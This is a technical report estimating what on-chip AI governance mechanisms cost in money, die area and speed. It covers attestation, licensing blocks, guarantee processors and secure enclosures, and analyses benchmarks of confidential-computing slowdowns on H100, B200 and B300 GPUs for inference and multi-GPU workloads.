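# What on-chip AI governance mechanisms cost in speed, silicon and money

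## The mechanisms and the kinds of cost they bring

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that neural networks need, together with its memory and circuit board. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVIDIA is their leading designer. An on-chip governance mechanism is a feature in the accelerator's silicon, firmware or enclosure that reports, proves or limits what the owner does with the chip. Researchers have proposed many such features to check compliance with AI regulation, export controls or a future treaty.

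On-chip governance mechanisms cost money, take up silicon and reduce computing speed, but few proposals quantify these effects. Ansari (2026) surveys 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and objects that policy papers invoke on-chip metering and hardware kill switches without assessing whether anyone can build them, at what cost and how soon. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, also lists cost, operational impact and lead time among the open challenges.

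### How accelerators work together, and why regulators look to them

Training a large model takes far more computation than one chip can deliver in a reasonable time. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100, the data-centre GPU it announced in 2022, gives the example of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that took eight weeks to train on 2,048 GPUs of the previous generation. O'Gara and colleagues put leading developers' clusters at more than 100,000 H100s. Developers divide the training data, the model or both among the chips, which must exchange intermediate results at every step.

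Much of that exchange runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. On the H100, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second in total, about seven times the bandwidth of PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. It can join up to 256 H100s, and slower networks such as InfiniBand connect these groups. A governance feature that slows the links can therefore slow the whole cluster, even if it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

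Regulators are interested in chips because the other inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. An accelerator is a physical object that a seller can withhold. The supply chain also relies on a few companies, and O'Gara and colleagues name TSMC in fabrication, NVIDIA in design and ASML in manufacturing equipment. They cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Rules for such a small class of products need not affect ordinary electronics.

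At present such rules rest on what developers choose to report. The EU AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to check the figure a developer declares. Within one country, a cloud provider could perhaps check it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that rival states may have no party they would all trust with such a deep view of their AI programmes. A signed report from the hardware would let a developer show compliance without handing over code or data. Export controls raise a similar problem, because the seller has little way of knowing where a chip goes after the first sale.

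### Four families of mechanism

The proposals differ in how much they add to the accelerator, and a good part of the difference in cost follows from that.

The lightest mechanisms add no hardware and use features already present. The H100's confidential-computing mode, for example, isolates a customer's workload from the operator of the machine, encrypts data moving between the GPU and the CPU, and lets the chip prove its state. The isolated area is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware whose contents the operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body to which NVIDIA belongs, defines a TEE by its data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity.

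The proof of state is called attestation. While the GPU starts up, circuitry on the die checks that NVIDIA has signed the firmware, and the chip records measurements of what it has loaded. The chip then signs the measurements with a private key held in its security module. The verifier uses the matching public key, which it received in advance, to confirm that the signature came from that chip, and compares the measurements with a list of known good values. NVIDIA provides the attestation tools, the reference values and the endorsing signatures, so anyone who relies on the result also relies on NVIDIA. That dependence is tolerable for a bank renting GPUs in the cloud but may be less so for a foreign government.

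A location check reuses the same kind of key. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, checks the signature on the reply, and uses the delay to estimate the chip's distance. The H100 also has counters that track operations, memory accesses and link traffic, which a regulator could adapt to report use. Ansari rates this as the cheapest route to metering and the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access the counters and they were designed for debugging.

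A second family of mechanisms adds new logic to the die. It includes tamper-resistant usage meters and security blocks. Security blocks are small circuits, repeated across the chip, that stop nearby logic from working unless they have received a valid licence. Under a licensing scheme, the regulator would issue a cryptographic key that expires after a set amount of computation, and the owner would then need a new one. This family also includes encryption circuits for NVLink. The H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt its PCIe traffic, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink would need the equivalent before several GPUs could share one confidential workload securely. The same circuits could cap the number of chips an owner can connect, since a chip without the right key could not read its neighbours' traffic.

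Other designs leave the main chip unchanged and add a component. The leading example is the guarantee processor, which is half of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) proposal. This separate, auditable processor monitors the accelerator and checks its use against agreed rules. It could sit on the accelerator's board, plug into a spare PCIe slot, or replace the network card that already carries the accelerator's data. Petrie and Aarne favor a modified network card partly because a third party might be able to build one without the chip designer's help. They accept that a retrofitted part may be easier for an attacker to disconnect than one on the die.

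The last family, the secure enclosure, addresses that weakness by putting a casing around the accelerator. A tamper-evident casing shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive casing also permanently disables the device when it detects an attack. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, but hold that a promise about future use also requires tamper response, since an owner could otherwise break the casing openly and keep using the device.

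Designers more often combine these families than choose between them. A usage meter is of little value without attestation to verify its readings, and a guarantee processor needs an enclosure to keep it attached. The cost of a complete scheme therefore includes the costs of several families, and a low figure for one component is a poor guide to the total.

### Four kinds of cost

One-off engineering cost covers design, verification, the masks that pattern the chip, and certification. This total does not depend on how many chips the maker sells, so the engineering cost per chip falls as volume rises. Per-unit cost recurs with every accelerator and covers extra die area, added parts, assembly and testing. The added parts count toward the bill of materials, which is the cost of the parts in each unit sold.

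Running cost accrues for as long as the accelerator works. It includes lost throughput, the power that the feature draws, and the staff who manage keys, answer auditors and renew licences. Risk cost is the expected loss from things going wrong, such as a licence server failing, an enclosure letting a repairable fault become a write-off, or a harmless vibration setting off a tamper sensor. Hardware faults are common enough in large clusters that, as O'Gara and colleagues note, a scheme tying a fixed set of chips together has to allow for replacing them.

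For one accelerator the four kinds add up as follows, with E for the one-off engineering cost, N for the number of chips that share it, U for cost per unit, R for running cost per year, p for the yearly chance of a damaging failure or false alarm, D for the damage it does, and T for years of service:

cost per accelerator = E/N + U + T × (R + p × D)

Published estimates tend to cover only one or two of these costs. Petrie and Aarne's list of design goals for flexHEG is unusually complete. Nine of its 25 requirements concern the burden on developers, including purchase cost, power, cooling, interconnect speed, false positives, reliability and disruption of the development workflow. However, these are targets rather than estimates, and they rely heavily on the word "minimal".

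### Time ratio and throughput loss

Reports of slowdown use two different measures, and benchmarks mix them. The time ratio is the time per step with the feature on divided by the time with it off. Throughput loss is the share of work per second that disappears when the feature goes on. For a time ratio r:

throughput loss = 1 − 1/r

Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds normally and 15 seconds with the feature on. The time ratio is 1.50. Throughput drops from six steps a minute to four, a loss of 33%. The phrase "50% slower" could describe this case or one where throughput has halved, which is a time ratio of 2.00.

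An owner with a fixed stock of accelerators loses a third of the output. An owner who must keep output level has to buy or rent 50% more accelerators, because the extra capacity needed grows as r − 1. The two figures are nearly equal for small slowdowns and diverge as the slowdown grows.

| Time ratio | Throughput loss | Extra accelerators needed to keep output level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2.0% | 2% |
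| 1.10 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1.50 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 2.00 | 50.0% | 100% |
| 5.00 | 80.0% | 400% |

### A reference accelerator

Percentages from different sources are comparable only when they are applied to the same chip. The SXM5 version of the H100, the module used in multi-GPU servers, is a reasonable choice even though newer chips have overtaken it. It was the first GPU with confidential computing, existing design estimates for governance features are based on it, and it has an active rental market.

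NVIDIA's (2022) technical introduction to the H100 lists 80 billion transistors and a die area of 814 mm². Those figures describe the full die, which has 144 processing units, of which the SXM5 product enables 132. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* reports that an outside analyst estimated the area at 822.88 mm² from a photograph, which is consistent with NVIDIA's figure after allowing for the cutting lines between dies. The article also gives NVIDIA's power figure of up to 700 watts.

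Prices are less certain. Spheron's *H100 Price Per Hour 2026* (2026), a GPU cloud vendor's guide, found cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 on 20 July 2026, with SXM5 modules near the top of that range. The server, networking and cooling cost extra. Rental rates differ between actual transactions and advertised prices. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction index of $2.74 per GPU-hour and a median advertised rate of $3.53 from only 36 listings. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

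| Quantity | H100 SXM5 | Working value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | 80 billion | NVIDIA |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² | NVIDIA |
| Power | up to 700 W | 700 W | HotHardware |
| Purchase price | $25,000–35,000 | $30,000 | Spheron |
| Rental per hour | $2.74–4.50 | $3 | EconoTimes, Asianet Newsable |

The working prices are round numbers within the quoted ranges, and the rental figure in particular will go out of date. The Russian-language article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites data from the price tracker Silicon Data showing that H100 rates rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to near $3 in August. It lists the newer B200 at $5.50 to $5.80 an hour, so the same percentage slowdown costs nearly twice as much on that chip.

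With these values, the kinds of cost can be compared. One per cent of the die is about 8 mm², and one per cent of the power is 7 watts. An accelerator rented around the clock earns $26,280 a year, so a 1% throughput loss costs about $263 a year, or between $790 and $1,580 over three to six years of service. The annual loss is close to the one-time cost of a part that adds 1% to the purchase price. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, since few accelerators are busy every hour. Risk cost can be just as large. If false alarms permanently disabled one device in a hundred each year (an invented rate, for illustration), the expected hardware loss would be $300 per accelerator per year, not counting interrupted training runs.

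### Why a privacy feature is an imperfect guide

Most measurements of slowdown are of confidential-computing mode, because customers can already switch it on. NVIDIA built that mode so that a hospital or a bank could use a machine run by someone else and keep its data private from the operator. A governance scheme may instead have to guard against the accelerator's owner, who controls the building and can spend years attacking the chip.

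A benchmark of confidential-computing mode therefore measures the combined slowdown from isolation, encrypted transfers and attestation, which together are one ingredient of governance. Some proposals need only part of this bundle. A location check, for example, requires a key and a signed reply but no encryption of the workload's data, so the benchmark overstates its slowdown. Licensing and metering schemes need more than the mode provides, because it does not enforce a compute budget or refuse unlicensed work. The measured slowdown also excludes any overhead from a guarantee processor or an enclosure.

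The components can also interfere with each other. A guarantee processor in a PCIe slot would have to read the GPU's memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne observe that confidential computing currently blocks third-party devices from doing so. NVIDIA might have to change its confidential computing mode before the two could work together, and benchmarks of the current version don't show how fast the changed version would run.

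## Measured slowdowns on a single GPU running a trained model

Most benchmarks of confidential-computing mode measure inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Servers combine requests into a batch, so one decode step produces one token for each request.

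At each step of running a model, the CPU sends the GPU a series of commands, copies over a few inputs and copies back the chosen tokens. Confidential-computing mode slows these exchanges but barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. The throughput loss therefore depends on how often the two chips communicate and whether the GPU sits idle while they do. Measured losses on one GPU range from undetectable to about half, and much of that variation comes from the software that serves the model.

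### Where the time goes

Normally the GPU reads data straight from the CPU's memory. In confidential-computing mode, the CPU side of the workload runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM). The processor encrypts the VM's memory, and the GPU cannot read it. Instead, according to Verma and Drean (2026) in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, the CPU encrypts the data and places it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it. Results return by the same path in reverse. NVIDIA engineers write in ACM Queue that the H100's copy engines have built-in encryption hardware for this purpose.

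Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that the detour slowed large transfers on a B300 from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. The B300 belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the Hopper generation of the H100 and H200. Opening more parallel streams within one program did not help, because the secure copies still ran one after another.

Decode moves only a few kilobytes per token, so bandwidth matters less than the fixed delay on each exchange. With confidential computing on, every command crosses an encrypted channel to a controller on the GPU. Verma and Drean found that issuing one command on a B300 took 26 microseconds with the mode on and 7.4 with it off. On Hopper, the time roughly doubled. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) measured slowdowns of up to 5.31 times for the same operation.

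The remaining delay comes from waiting for data to be copied. A modern server normally requests a copy of the finished tokens and prepares the next step without waiting for the copy to arrive. In confidential-computing mode, the request does not return until the encrypted transfer is complete. The CPU cannot send the next step's commands during that wait, so the GPU runs out of work. This delay recurs at every step, even though the copy may contain only a few hundred bytes.

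The mode usually has little effect on work done inside the GPU. Yin and Wang ran 96,000 large matrix multiplications in one uninterrupted sequence on a B300, which took 7.03 seconds with the mode off and 7.04 with it on. A test of the GPU's own memory ran at 91% of its normal speed. One exception is a program that relies on the GPU to fetch data from CPU memory on demand, a technique called unified virtual memory. Yang and colleagues found that some kernels (functions that run on the GPU) in such programs took more than 100,000 times as long.

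Computation stays fast partly because the mode blocks outside access to the GPU's memory instead of encrypting it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists the H100's unencrypted memory as a security weakness and predicts that the next generation will fix it, but Verma and Drean describe Blackwell's memory as unencrypted too. A governance scheme that had to protect this memory from an owner with physical access might need to encrypt it, and these benchmarks don't measure how much that would slow the GPU.

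### How the B200 study isolated the cost

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed single-GPU measurements. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They used one server with eight B200s, another Blackwell GPU, and compared runs on the same GPU and disks with an identical copy of the model.

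The two runs in each pair differed only in their confidential state, which combines the GPU's own confidential mode with protection of the VM by Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential VMs. Both were on in one run and off in the other, so the "on" figures include any slowdown from encrypting the CPU's memory as well as the slowdown from the GPU's mode.

The researchers restarted the server between runs because leftover state from an earlier job can slow the GPU. An early run without a restart showed a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%. They also avoided the GPU's usual event timers, which the mode disables so that attackers can't infer secrets from timing. Comparisons within each pair are well controlled, but comparisons between models are less well controlled because the researchers gathered the data over several weeks with several software versions.

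### A cost per command

Asad and Grunseid also wrote a small test program with no serving software around it, which let them time a single command to start a kernel. The command took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on, about 12 more. Waiting for the GPU to finish cost nothing extra. They propose a simple model:

extra time per step = commands per step × 12 microseconds

Serving software can cut the number of commands with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence that the CPU replays with one command. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, splits its recording at each of the model's attention layers. For Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, it still sends about 185 commands per decode step. At 12 microseconds each, they add 2.2 milliseconds to each step.

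The measured slowdown is close to that. With a batch of eight requests, the B200 produced 1,772 tokens per second with the mode off and 1,179 with it on, a throughput loss of 33.5%. That works out to 4.51 milliseconds per step with the mode off and 6.79 with it on, a difference of 2.27 milliseconds and a ratio of 1.50.

The extra time per step is fixed, so it matters less when each step takes longer. Adding the same 2.27 milliseconds to a 20-millisecond step would reduce throughput by about 10%. Asad and Grunseid expect the throughput loss for this model to fall towards 15% at the batch sizes common in production. Recording all of a step's commands in one graph removes most of the loss at any batch size. In a synthetic decode step with 181 commands, the time ratio was 2.41 when the CPU sent every command separately and 1.04 when one graph held them all.

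The model fits less exactly than Asad and Grunseid suggest. They calculated the figure of 185 commands from the measured gap, so the match is not an independent prediction. In the synthetic step without a graph, the mode added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per command. The cost rose to about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential group. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum.

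Yin and Wang dispute the cause as well. They profiled a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300 with 128 simultaneous requests, where throughput fell from 5,070 to 3,729 tokens per second. Nearly all the extra time appeared in 1,138 operations that set up a small buffer and copied it to the GPU. Their average time rose from 32 to 1,389 microseconds. Slow commands cannot easily explain this case. The time per token grew by 8.7 milliseconds, and if each slow command added 12 microseconds, it would take more than 700 of them per step to account for the increase.

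Their evidence that the copies cause the slowdown is mixed. Patches that combined the copies or reused the buffers barely helped, but changing the scheduling did help, so the delay may come from scheduling and only show up in the copies. The two explanations probably apply under different conditions, with command overhead mattering most for short steps with small batches and blocked copies mattering most on busy servers that depend on overlap.

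### The same chip with different software

Overlap explains the widest range in the B200 study. Asad and Grunseid tested SGLang, another open-source serving program, in three situations: the released version with overlap on, a model whose design forces SGLang to turn overlap off whether or not confidential computing is on, and a version with added patches for confidential computing.

| Model and software | Simultaneous requests | Tokens/s, mode off | Tokens/s, mode on | Throughput loss |
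|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, released SGLang, overlap on | 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, released SGLang, overlap on | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, overlap off in both runs | 16 | 1,195 | 1,161 | 2.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, overlap off in both runs | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 to 32 | not listed | not listed | −0.2% to 0.6% |

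With overlap on, the loss grew slightly as the server became busier, whereas the overhead-per-command model predicts that it should shrink. The loss persisted because each blocked copy left the GPU idle between steps, and larger batches did not remove the wait. At 64 requests, GPU utilisation was 74% with the mode off and 57% with it on.

The main patch moves the blocking copy to a separate worker thread on the CPU. The copy still blocks that thread, but the scheduler can keep sending commands to the GPU. Another patch replaces the disabled event timers, which SGLang needs to find the fastest of several versions of a kernel. A third stops the software from requesting pinned memory, a kind of CPU memory that normally speeds up copies but doesn't here.

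The table's three models differ greatly in size, so the fall from 39% to under 1% does not show the effect of the patches alone. A 72-billion-parameter model takes longer per step than an 8-billion one, so a fixed delay would slow it by a smaller percentage even without patches. A single-GPU test is better evidence for the patches, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as with the mode off. The "under 1%" figure also depends on the mix of requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the patched server had a median loss of 1.2% and a worst case of 6.5%.

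A software setting can also shrink the reported loss by lowering the baseline. Yin and Wang turned off overlap in vLLM on a B300 and measured 4,104 tokens per second with confidential-computing mode on and 4,153 with it off, a loss of about 1%. But an owner who did not need the mode would leave overlap on and get 4,522 tokens per second, so the owner's real loss is 9%. Turning off overlap did help when the mode was on, raising throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second.

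### Power and memory

Confidential-computing mode did not raise the GPU's power draw in any of Asad and Grunseid's tests. With overlap off, the B200 drew 728 watts at 64 requests without confidential computing and 712 with it. With overlap on, enabling the mode lowered power draw from 687 to 543 watts because the GPU was idle more often.

In the overlap test, turning the mode on lowered power draw but raised energy per output token by 29%, from about 62 millijoules to 80 (watts divided by output tokens per second). With overlap off, the mode hardly changed energy per token. The increase therefore comes mostly from lost throughput, and the patches should remove it along with the slowdown.

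The mode also reserves 700 megabytes of the B200's memory when the driver starts, about 0.4% of the 183 gigabytes normally available to users. This amount does not grow with the workload. An operator may still notice it, because serving programs assign a fixed share of free memory to the stored context of ongoing requests.

### Why other studies report different losses

The earliest measurements suggested that confidential-computing mode slowed models only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries. Several of its authors worked at Phala, a company that builds confidential-computing services. With vLLM 0.5.4 and one request at a time, an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 fell from 132 to 123 tokens per second, a loss of 6.9%. The loss on an H200 was 8.8%.

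The 70-billion-parameter model showed no measurable slowdown on the H100, but it was already running very slowly. Compressed to fit on one GPU, it produced about 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. The smaller model had needed only about half a millisecond extra per token, which would be too small to measure in a 400-millisecond step. The slowdown would be easier to see in a large model running on faster software.

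Later losses are larger partly because ordinary servers have become faster. On an H200 with vLLM 0.22.1, Yin and Wang found that overlap raised throughput by 10% with the mode off but did not raise it with the mode on, so the loss was about 1% without overlap and 11% with it. Faster chips have a similar effect because they shorten the arithmetic but not the secure exchanges. For the same model, the loss was about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a less powerful Blackwell GPU, and 26% on a B300, although the two machines required different builds of vLLM.

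In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym tested an H100 rented on Google Cloud. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 15.0% for Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and by 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure.

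Wang and colleagues' latency results need more caution because they sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, while in a separate test the server completed at most 1.54. The first token took an average of 280 seconds to arrive with the mode off and 341 with it on, and most of that wait was probably queueing. The second test is more useful to an operator. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests with the mode on, against 40 with it off. They did not profile the GPU or name the serving software, so their results cannot show how much of the loss a patch would recover.

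NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives much lower figures for the B300. With patched SGLang and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, the performance loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% over 14 combinations of load and prompt length, with an average of 3.9%. The company advertises performance of "up to 98%", which only two of the 14 results reach. The model is too large for one GPU, so these figures also include some slowdown from encrypted traffic over NVLink. NVIDIA attributes the smaller losses to the copy worker and replacement timer from the B200 study, and to wider use of CUDA graphs.

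The name of a serving program is a poor guide to how much it slows down, because versions differ. In a university study, *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, Park and Thans (2026) found overheads of 1% to 13% with vLLM and 3% to 66% with SGLang. Verma and Drean found the reverse on Blackwell, where the time between tokens grew by as little as 1% with programs that NVIDIA had adapted, including SGLang, and by 30% to over 100% with vLLM. The vLLM increases correspond to throughput losses of roughly 23% to 50%. Park and Thans probably tested SGLang before NVIDIA's changes were added.

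Some of these figures are hard to compare because their units are unclear. Park and Thans report an overhead above 150% for a server that keeps part of the model in CPU memory, which can't be a throughput loss because a server can't lose more than 100% of its throughput. If all their overheads are increases in running time, 66% would mean a throughput loss of 40%.

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar puzzle. For an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, it reports a throughput overhead of 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64. But the reported time between tokens grew by 74% and 35% respectively, which would better fit throughput losses of 42% and 26%. The paper also describes EnclaveX's overhead as negligible, but only compared with a VM already in confidential-computing mode. Some of the authors work for Scontain, which supplies the software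 that EnclaveX adds.

The largest loss on an H100 comes from a workload that switches between models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) made one GPU take turns running three models of seven or eight billion parameters, loading a model at each switch. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher with confidential computing off, which means that turning it on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. The whole difference came from loading. Once a model was loaded, the GPU processed requests at the same rate in both modes. In both modes, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference.

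| Measured by | GPU | Software and workload | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | vLLM 0.5.4, 8B model, single requests | 6.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Unnamed software, 7B and 30B models, overloaded server | 15.0–17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models taking turns | 31–41% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM with default settings, four models | 13–28% |
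| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Released SGLang, 8B model | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Patched SGLang, 72B model | −0.2% to 6.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 (several) | Patched SGLang, 397B model | 1.0–7.5% |

The low figures for adapted software come from companies with a commercial interest. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, Confidential.ai is in the confidential-computing business, and Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, serves models inside TEEs. Confidential.ai and Tinfoil also published large slowdowns for unadapted software, and the explanation for the improvement is specific enough for others to check. But the university studies did not test the patched versions, so the low figures have not been independently confirmed.

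### Loading, start-up and attestation

Steady throughput doesn't include the delays before a server answers its first request. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation takes or how long a confidential VM takes to start. These delays hardly matter when a server runs one model for weeks, but they recur for an operator who often restarts machines or switches models.

Better software can greatly shorten loading. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59-gigabyte model, onto a B300 with the standard loader. When they divided the transfer among eight GPU contexts prepared in advance, each with its own secure copy path, loading took 8.4 seconds. Both runs had confidential-computing mode on, so the speedup comes from the loader and doesn't measure how much the mode slows loading. The result suggests that a server switching between models could avoid much of the loss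 that Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found.

*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, found that attestation added a fixed delay of two to six seconds at the start of each chat on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The delay included contacting Microsoft's and NVIDIA's verification services. NVIDIA describes attestation as a check at start-up that does not slow later requests. A governance scheme might require proof more often, and the slowdown would then depend on the interval. If a regulator required a new proof every hour and the chip stopped working for six seconds each time, it would lose 0.17% of its throughput. At one proof per minute it would lose 10%, unless it could keep working while it waited for the reply.

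## Measured slowdowns in training and across several GPUs

On a single GPU, confidential-computing mode mainly slows data exchanges with the CPU. When several GPUs share a model, it also slows the exchanges they make with each other at every step. Even so, serving a large model on four or eight GPUs can reduce throughput by as little as 1.5% to 3%. Training loses more, with measured reductions of 10% to 32% on eight GPUs. All of these measurements come from single machines, whereas the largest training runs use thousands.

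### What the GPUs exchange

Developers have four main ways to divide a model's work among GPUs, and they often combine them.

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different slice of the training data. Each GPU uses its slice to compute gradients, which indicate how to change the model's weights, and the GPUs must average these gradients before updating the model. The amount of data they exchange to do this depends on the size of the model, so a larger batch adds arithmetic without adding traffic.

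Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across GPUs, so each GPU computes only a partial result. The GPUs exchange and add these results after each of the layer's two main blocks. This traffic grows with the number of tokens in the batch, and the next block usually has to wait for it.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. The experts are spread across GPUs, which send tokens back and forth. Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different GPUs, so each GPU passes its output only to the next one. It usually produces the least traffic.

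The operation that adds results from all GPUs and returns the total to each is called an all-reduce. In the common ring version, each GPU cuts its data into as many pieces as there are GPUs. The pieces travel round the ring while each GPU adds its own contribution, and then the finished totals travel round again. The blog post *GPU Confidential Computing* gives the traffic for N GPUs and S bytes of data:

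bytes sent per GPU = 2 × (N − 1)/N × S

In a ring of two GPUs, each GPU sends S bytes. In a ring of eight, each sends 1.75 × S, and the amount stays below 2 × S however many GPUs join. Each GPU sends 2 × (N − 1) messages, which is 2 in a ring of two and 14 in a ring of eight. As GPUs join the ring, the total per-byte overhead therefore grows little, while the total from a fixed overhead on each message grows almost in proportion to the number of GPUs.

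### From trusted links to encrypted links

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic. Their multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, relies on the links and the NVSwitch chips that join them being secure. This is a weak basis for a governance scheme, because the owner has physical access to the links.

Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits for NVLink. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one reply states that performance "will not degrade" because the circuits run at or near the speed of the link. Software support came later than the hardware. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 listed confidential computing on the B200 for single-GPU use only, and the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced a production deployment with encrypted NVLink the following March. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 and B300 for multi-GPU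 use, which requires the operator to put every GPU on the machine into confidential mode and assign them all to one VM.

With confidential mode off, NVSwitch can perform the additions in an all-reduce through a feature called multicast. Blackwell's stricter confidential mode treats the switch as untrusted and doesn't let it read the data, so the GPUs have to do the additions and pass more data among themselves. Verma and Drean consider the loss of in-switch addition structural, but they expect NVIDIA to be able to fix the extra delay on each command. That delay about doubles on Blackwell when the operator moves from single-GPU to multi-GPU mode. They found no similar jump on Hopper.

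### How much slower the links become

Asad and Grunseid measured the links between four B200s with the mode off and on.

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies by the GPUs' copy engines | – | – | 11–12% less bandwidth |
| Copies by the GPUs' cores | – | – | 18% less bandwidth |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% less bandwidth |
| All-to-all (the expert-parallel pattern) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% less bandwidth |
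| Short write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | about 4 times the delay |

Their paper reports a 10% fall in bandwidth for both the all-reduce and all-to-all tests, but the bandwidths listed beside those entries give falls of 16% and 13%, respectively. The difference matters because they argue that overlapping transfers hide part of the slowdown from encryption in these operations, yet the corrected falls are no smaller than those for plain copies by the copy engines.

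The lost bandwidth creates a cost that larger batches do not remove. Suppose the GPUs spend a share f of each step waiting for an all-reduce. The transfer takes 185/156, or 1.19, times as long with the mode on, so:

time ratio = 1 + 0.19 × f

If the GPUs spend a fifth of each step waiting for communication, the step becomes about 4% longer. In tensor and expert parallelism, doubling the batch roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the traffic, so the fraction of the step spent waiting, f, stays about the same. In data parallelism, the traffic does not depend on the batch size, so a larger batch on each GPU reduces the percentage slowdown.

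Asad and Grunseid attribute the multi-GPU cost to encryption on NVLink. Verma and Drean's comparison of GPU generations suggests that encryption is only part of the cause. They found that the mode added a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell, and 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, which does not encrypt the link. Large transfers kept 89% of their bandwidth on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper. They attribute the delay to work NVIDIA's closed firmware does before each exchange, though they could not inspect that firmware.

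A scheme that capped cluster size by giving each chip a key for its links would need encryption or authentication on NVLink, but it might not need the other parts of confidential-computing mode. If the gap between Hopper and Blackwell is a fair guide, encryption itself accounts for about five percentage points of the lost bandwidth on large transfers. This estimate is rough because it compares two different chips, and nobody has published a test in which link encryption was the only change.

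### Serving a model on four and eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid's main serving test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active per token. They ran it on SGLang with the patches for confidential computing and sent 32 simultaneous requests, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. On eight GPUs, the median throughput loss over five runs was 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another. On four GPUs, it was 1.5%.

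The four-GPU setup also delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput, so an owner would have good reason to run two four-GPU copies of this model even without the mode. The owner can therefore limit the loss by using four GPUs with no real sacrifice here, but could not do so with a model too large to fit on four.

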